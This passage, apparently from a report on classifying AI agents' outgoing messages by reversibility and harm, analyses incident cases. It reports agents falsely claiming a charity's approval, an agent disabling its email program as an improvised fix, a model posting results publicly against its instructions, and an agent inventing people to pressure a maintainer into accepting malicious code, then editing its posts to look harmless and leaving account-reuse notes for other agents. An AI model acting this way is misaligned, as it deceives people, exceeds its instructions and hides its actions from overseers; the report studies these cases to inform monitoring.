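A real email can belong in several rows. One group of calls in Anthropic's sample came from agents that automatically sent people meeting reminders "with gathered information". On scales from 1 to 10, Claude gave the group an average of 7.6 for autonomy but 1.7 for risk. The low risk score seems reasonable if the information is an agenda. But the reminder would disclose a secret if it included the firm's budget and went to a supplier who was attending the meeting.

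The row on confidential attachments also shows why an agent should not improvise a remedy. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent in a conflict over confidential information had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its email program entirely, without properly checking that the information was gone. If the purchasing agent did this after sending the lawyer's memo, the supplier would still have its copy, and the agent could no longer email to ask for it back.

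### Emails from the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project in which AI agents have their own computers and a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in 2025 when four agents based on Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. The organisers had asked the agents to reduce global poverty, and later to create a popular puzzle game. One agent built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and all four promoted it.

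The charity Heifer International declined the tool in two replies. The agents then told other organisations that Heifer had approved it, and one agent wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally". Most of the emails contained errors or inventions, but only a few dozen reached a person because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

Classing messages by tool would count all 300 attempts as irreversible, although most affected no one. The emails that arrived fit the row on factual answers, since the sender could withdraw each false claim by writing to the recipient. But the table leaves out Heifer, which suffered from claims in emails it never received and could not easily correct them without knowing who had read them. The organisers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, which prevents new claims but does not correct the old ones.

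On 25 December 2025, an AI Village agent running Claude Opus 4.5 prepared an email thanking Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, for his work. The programmer Simon Willison published part of the agent's log, which shows that at 18:39 UTC it had entered Pike's address and a subject line but had not yet written the message. Deleting the draft then would have kept the email from reaching Pike. The agent later sent it, and Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agents Unsolicited Act of Kindness* quotes his furious response. He objected to being thanked by machines whose makers were, in his view, wrecking the planet and society.

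None of the five rows fits this email. It contained no commitments, secrets or errors. Pike was angry that a machine had thanked him at all. The organisers could apologise, but taking back the thanks would hardly help.

A system that classed messages by their text alone would struggle to predict which recipients would take offence, because a message that offends one person might amuse another. Security expert Schneier (2026) published two emails from AI agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. One agent had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Schneier called the emails "vaguely coherent" and joked that many humans also write to him with random security problems.

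### A result posted in the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that disclosed its results publicly during internal testing. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better way to adjust the training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on the code-sharing site GitHub. It opened a publicly visible *pull request*, a proposal to change a project's code.

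OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other participants had already seen the method and used it. Closing the request could not remove the method from their submissions or from the people and systems that had learned it. Six later record-setting submissions cite it. One came from another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had read the request while the company Prime Intellect was testing the model on the contest.

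*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists opening a pull request among internal changes and labels it "reversible". That is usually fair inside a company, where colleagues can reject the proposal and keep it to themselves. But in OpenAI's case, opening a pull request on a public project published its result. Agents can post text on both Slack and GitHub, so whether a post is classed as reversible has to depend on who can read it.

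The disclosure also seems to have done little harm. The contest participants got a useful method and credited OpenAI's model for it. Waghmare and Sufi keep reversibility separate from severity because an irreversible action may matter very little, and an action that a company can put right may still do it serious harm first.

### Messages that put pressure on a maintainer

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could attack simulated computer networks. It had given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions outside the test's limits, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

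In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a real maintainer of the project's code to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert, worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there, and notified the users the agent had contacted. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

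The refusal prevented the worst effect by keeping the code out of the project. Removing the agent's posts kept new readers from seeing them, and notifying the users corrected their belief about whom they had been dealing with. But the maintainer could not recover the time spent on the invented people, and may be warier of the next genuine newcomer.

Some messages had effects before AISI and GitHub removed anything. One agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same test, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. When someone publicly questioned the malicious proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Many schemes would class an edit as reversible, but this edit could mislead new readers, and people who had seen the original still remembered it.

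Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which leaves it uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. The answer matters for deciding how to train the model, but the maintainer needed the same information either way.

The case also shows a weakness in judging messages one at a time. Several comments supporting a proposed change are a deception if the commenters do not exist, but each might pass a check on its own because such comments are normal on a software project. OpenAI found a similar problem with its long-running model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. A monitor for outgoing messages has to detect the pattern before the agent sends the message that persuades somebody.
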